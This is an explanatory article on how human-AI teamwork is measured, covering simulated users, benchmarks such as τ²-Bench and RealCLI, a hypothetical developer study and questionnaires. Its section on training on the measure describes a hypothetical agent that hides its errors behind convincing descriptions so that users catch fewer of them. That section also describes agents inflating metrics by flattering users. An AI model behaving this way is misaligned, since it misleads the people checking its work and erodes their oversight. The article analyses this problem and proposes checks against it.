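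They want to keep standalone tests, because an AI's own abilities still matter. A self-driving car, for example, has to drive safely by itself. But it also shares the road with human drivers and may hand control back to a person, and a test of the car alone covers neither.

One objection is that studies with people are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share test platforms, recruit participants online and save the third tier for promising systems. They point to LMArena, a leaderboard that already relies on crowdsourced judgements of AI models. These steps would make a single session cheaper, but they would not shorten a test of adaptation, because people recruited online for an hour have no history as a team.

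Another objection is that all this is ordinary research on human-computer interaction, a field that already has ways to measure trust, workload and shared awareness. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those methods depend on surveys, trained observers or people thinking aloud, none of which would work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. A leaderboard would need signals from usage logs instead. That is a good answer for leaderboards, but a firm that tests one agent with its own staff can use the existing methods.

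### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a model that plays the human partner in an automated test. In one part of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), it plays a phone company's customer whose mobile data has stopped working. The model gets general guidelines, a description of the problem and sometimes a persona, such as a retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. It also gets 30 tools for operating a mock phone.

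The AI agent being tested has its own tools for the customer's account. It can use them to turn on roaming, but it has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works.

The researchers also let the agent operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a user instead, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Both models date from early 2025, so current scores will differ, but the comparison helps separate an agent's technical ability from its ability to guide someone else.

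Simulated users also make mistakes. Reviewers found errors by the simulated user in 16% of conversations about phones, where it had a mock phone to use, and in 40% to 47% of conversations about shopping and flights, where it had no tools. The mock phone probably helped because the simulated user could check the phone's status instead of making something up. In 13% of the flight conversations, the simulated user's error made the task impossible for the agent.

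### How closely simulated users match people

A simulated user can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a person. For *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers judged whether a person with the same information would have replied similarly, and found only 4 of 312 replies incorrect. But even if each reply is believable, the replies as a whole may be far more polite or complete than what real people write.

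Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. All of them worked with the same agent on 165 customer service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. For each kind of behaviour, the researchers calculated

Similarity = 100 × 2 × the smaller rate / (simulated rate + human rate)

When GPT-4o played the user, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Its similarity score for politeness was therefore 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100. The next table shows the scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulated user with the highest overall score. The last column compares groups of people with each other, which gives a realistic maximum.

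| Similarity to people (out of 100) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given per message | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| How often the agent succeeds | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The average gives communication style as much weight as the agent's success rate. For predicting only how often an agent will succeed, the row for success is more useful, and there this simulated user comes close to the human figure. Others don't, with the agent succeeding up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, compared with 63.6% with people. The simulated users tended to volunteer every detail and cooperate patiently when the agent made mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by writing their findings into one model's instructions,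 but in a small test its overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

They also found that people often disagreed with the program that scored the tasks. When the program marked a conversation as a failure, people rated it successful 70.6% of the time, and when it marked one as a success, they rated it unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time. Either can be wrong, because the program can reject a valid alternative solution, and a customer who can't see the database may not know that the agent changed the wrong order.

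*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people in four countries do 18 of the same shopping tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was close, at 45.2%, but the differences at particular difficulty levels were larger and went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

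Some of this mismatch would appear even with a perfect simulated user, because the researchers judged difficulty from only five runs per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), and the task would then be placed in the hardest group.

The differences between groups of people are less likely to be due to chance. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A firm that tested only with simulated users could miss that its agent serves some customers worse than others.

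Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They attributed the failure to the agent in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones. Simulated users are therefore a poor basis for measuring who causes failures in real teams. For choosing between agents, Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

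### What automated benchmarks measure

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a person and an agent share a workspace and act at any time instead of taking turns. Together they plan trips, analyse data or write the related-work section of a paper. The benchmark works with real or simulated users and measures whether the team delivers a result in time, how good the result is and how evenly the members share the initiative. The initiative score is an entropy that runs from 0, if one member takes all the initiative, to 1, if they share it equally. If the person makes 9 of the 10 suggestions that steer the work, the score is 0.47.

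The quality score averages only the plans that were delivered, so a team can score higher while delivering fewer. In the simulated version, GPT-4o working alone delivered 87.3% of its travel plans, with an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. With a simulated user, it delivered 74.5%, with an average quality of 0.64. If undelivered plans count as 0, the average is 0.52 for the agent alone and 0.48 for the team.

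*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests agents that operate a computer through typed commands. Each of its 101 tasks has two versions. In one, the agent gets complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals them gradually, changes a requirement or asks for something risky, such as bundling up sensitive files. Overall success rates were essentially the same in both versions. The agents did fairly well at checking their work and recovering from failures, but worse at following a change of direction, being open about risks and leaving risky decisions to the user.

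RealCLI's scoring makes small differences look large. An agent gets 1 point for a type of situation if it handles at least 75% of the cases perfectly, and 0 otherwise. Each type appears in about 12 tasks on average, so an agent typically gets the point with 9 successes but not with 8. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 75% would score 0 about a third of the time.

| | Recovery | Responsibility | Adaptation |
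|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Not scored separately | Not scored | Not scored |
| Collaborative Gym | Not scored separately | Only who takes the initiative | Not scored |
| RealCLI | Scored | Whether the agent leaves risky decisions to the user | Only to changes within a task |

Recovery is the easiest of the three to automate. *SecondChance* (2026) resumes conversations from τ²-Bench in which the agent has made an error. Human reviewers checked a sample to see whether the data were correct by the end, whether the agent had told the user about the error before fixing it, and whether the user had agreed to the fix. By this standard, an agent that corrects its mistake without telling the user has not fully recovered.

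The type of human involvement also matters. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compares users who can answer questions, give feedback or control protected actions. In tasks with safety-critical actions, the safety rate was 100% when users could only control protected actions, and far lower when they could only answer questions or only give feedback.

A benchmark made of separate tasks can't show lasting change, because the partners never build up a history. And if a model playing the user divided the blame for a failure, its answer would reflect the model's opinions rather than a team member's.

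### A study from start to finish

A study of teamwork needs tasks to which the person can contribute, and having real participants does not guarantee this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that people took 2.11 times as long to reproduce published computations by hand as with an agent. But in 19 of 25 sessions, the agent did everything except two setup steps. The time difference is good evidence that the agent saves time, but it provides little information about how people and the agent work together.

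Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real problems from open-source software projects and comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The invented study below adds the tests of recovery, responsibility and adaptation. In each team, two developers fix bugs one afternoon a week for twelve weeks. The researchers randomly assign the teams to three groups. One group's coding agent gets an update halfway through, another group keeps the same agent throughout, and the third has no agent.

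| Week | What happens | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers work without AI, and the agent does the same bugs alone | Baselines for team gain, and whether developers agree on who checks what |
| 2–6 | Two groups work with the agent, and researchers plant 10 errors in each team's work | Bugs fixed, errors caught, time to restore working code, reliance and trust |
| 7–11 | One group gets the updated agent, and researchers plant 10 more errors | The same, plus the jump at the update and the trend after it |
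| 12 | Everyone works without AI | Bugs fixed, compared with week 1 and with the group that never had AI |
| Afterwards | Developers divide 100 points of blame for an error that reached the finished code | Each member's blame minus their causal share |

Teams get the bugs in different orders, so a hard set in week 7 can't be mistaken for an effect of the update. The planted errors copy mistakes the agent has made before and appear at irregular intervals. For a random half of the bugs, developers write down their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's. They don't do this for every bug because answering first changes how people rely on advice. After the developers have divided the blame, the researchers tell them which errors were planted.

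Suppose the average results are as follows.

| | Updated agent | Same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed in week 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Bugs fixed in week 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Bugs fixed in week 11 | 15 | 13 |
| Planted errors caught in weeks 2–6 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Planted errors caught in weeks 7–11 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The teams with the updated agent now miss half of the planted errors instead of a fifth. A manager who looked only at bugs fixed would not see this, and would conclude that the update succeeded after a brief dip. The developers may not have learned where the new version makes mistakes, or its mistakes may be harder to see. Planting the same errors in both groups' work would help to tell these explanations apart.

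Suppose also that all groups fixed 8 bugs in week 1. In week 12, the groups that had worked with AI fixed 7, and the group that never had it fixed 9. The difference of 2 then combines the AI users' loss of 1 with an improvement of 1 that they missed.

### Counting teams instead of people

The two developers in a team share an agent, a codebase and most of their decisions, so their results are not independent. If one finds a good way to check the agent's work, both do better. "Bugs fixed" is also a single number for the whole team. The sample size is therefore the number of teams. If 20 teams each complete ten sessions, the 200 results are not independent either, a problem that also weakened the drone study of message patterns.

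Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. They need roughly

Teams per group = 15.7 × V / 0.5²

where V is the variance of the result they compare, as a multiple of the variance of a single session's score. If half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between teams and the rest is random noise, the numbers are as follows.

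| What the researchers compare | V | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 1 | 63 |
| The average of five sessions | 0.6 | 38 |
| The change from five sessions before the update to five after it | 0.2 | 13 |

Repeated sessions help most when researchers compare each team with its own past, because lasting differences between teams then cancel out. With 13 teams in each of the three groups, the study needs 78 developers for twelve afternoons.

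Thirteen teams per group would still be too few for the session without AI. That session happens only once, so the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers could add more sessions without AI at the end, but the developers would start to regain their skills.

Trust and blame belong to individuals, but teammates still influence each other. For such measures,

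Effective sample size = people / (1 + (people per team − 1) × similarity)

where similarity is the correlation between teammates' answers. If it is 0.2, the 26 developers in a group count as about 22 independent people.

### What questionnaires can and can't show

People's opinions of an AI partner don't always match the team's results. Siu and colleagues showed this in 2021 with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on limited hints from each other. People played with an AI that followed fixed rules and with one that had learned the game through training. They clearly preferred the rule-based partner, although teams scored about equally well with either. Similarly, the developers in METR's trial felt faster but worked more slowly.

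A questionnaire can show whether people would want to keep working with an AI, though it can't replace a measure of performance. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers how well a partner cooperates during one task, for example whether it makes its aims clear. Its 15 statements are based on an existing list of eight qualities of a good partner, such as being reliable and open to direction. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements: three about the team, three about the person's own contribution and three about the partner's. People answer on a scale from 1 to 6.

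The researchers tested the scales on 409 people in three studies. Students played Hanabi, online participants checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and Tesla drivers rated their car's trip planner. The 94 Hanabi players each played with another person, a rule-based AI and an AI that had learned by playing.

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Team | Own contribution | Partner's contribution |
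|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rule-based AI | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| AI that learned by playing | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The cooperativity scale separated the partners in the order the researchers had predicted. People who agreed with one of its statements also tended to agree with the others (a consistency of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1). The researchers dropped one statement that fitted poorly, leaving 14.

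The questions about people's own contribution worked less well. Their consistency averaged only 0.55, and players gave themselves about the same score whoever they played with. They may have overrated themselves, or the game may have given them no way to contribute less. Including these answers in the total makes partners look more alike than they do on the other questions alone.

Players filled in the questionnaires after learning whether their partner had been a person or an AI. The small gap between the person and the rule-based AI may therefore partly reflect what players think of AI in general. Cooperativity scores also correlated at 0.74 with players' ratings of their partner's competence, so the scale may partly measure a general good impression.

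Attig and colleagues have not yet linked either scale to objective results such as task performance or error rates. A firm could reasonably use the cooperativity scale to compare how cooperative two agents seem to its staff, but a high score is not evidence that staff catch the agent's mistakes.

### When developers train on the measure

A measure can be accurate until developers start training systems to score well on it. *SWE-Together* (2026), for example, counts how often a simulated user has to correct a coding agent, on the reasoning that a stronger agent needs fewer corrections. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors a month and its user corrects 16. Its developer trains a new version to need fewer corrections. The new version still makes 20 errors a month, but it describes its work so convincingly that the user notices and corrects only 8. Corrections have halved, but the errors left in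 the work have risen from 4 to 12.

Other measures have similar loopholes. An agent can raise its count of clarifying questions by asking pointless ones, and its trust scores by flattering users. An agent trained with an unusually patient simulated user may work well only with patient people.

Kulveit and colleagues sensibly advise checking what a usage signal measures before training on it, but developers should also check again afterwards. Training changes the agent, so even if users' corrections were a good sign of errors before, they may now be a poor one. The second check should use a measure that played no part in training, such as the share of planted errors that people catch.

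Kulveit and colleagues think work on team benchmarks can go ahead before this problem is solved, because developers could also improve their scores through better software around the model or better training data. That avoids training directly on the measure, but a developer who tries a hundred designs and keeps the one with the best score can still pick one that exploits the measure's flaws.

### Do measures from human teams apply?

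The dispute over the word "teammate" matters more for some measures than for others. Anyone who agrees with Ben Shneiderman that AI is a tool can still count the errors that reach the finished accounts, since a wrong entry does the same damage whatever people call the software. Measures that assume a shared commitment are harder to apply to AI. A human colleague can set aside her own plans for the team, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI.

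Attig and colleagues argue that people can experience an AI as a teammate if they see it as pursuing goals and contributing to a shared one. They thought the trip planner had too little agency for this, so they didn't use the teaming scale for it. The scale measures a person's experience, which is real and may affect how that person works. But Shneiderman could accept every score and still argue that a high score reflects the misunderstanding he warned about.

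Another mistake is to treat a feature of the AI as a feature of the team. Human teams often work better when members know who knows what, and a developer can give an agent a record of each colleague's expertise. The team may still lack this shared knowledge, because the agent may not use the record and people may ignore its referrals. A test would compare the same teams with and without the record. If 16 of 20 questions reach the right person in both cases, the record hasn't improved how the team directs questions, even though the software works.

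Individual productivity doesn't prove good teamwork either. In Sankaran and Banerjee's research sprint, members of each team worked in private AI sessions and then struggled to combine the results. One participant wrote that "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work". One team's AI-written summary had so many unexplained acronyms that other members had trouble understanding it. In another team, one person decided alone how to merge everyone's work. Afterwards, every team wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel, and nobody asked for a stronger model.

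All three teams came from one organisation, and Sankaran and Banerjee say that clearer roles or more practice might have solved the problems without any change to the AI. They propose a controlled comparison in which some teams can see each other's AI sessions and stop at set points to review the output together, while others use ordinary tools with the same amount of support. They would measure how often members build on each other's AI output, how much of it the team reviews together and how often the parts fail to fit together.
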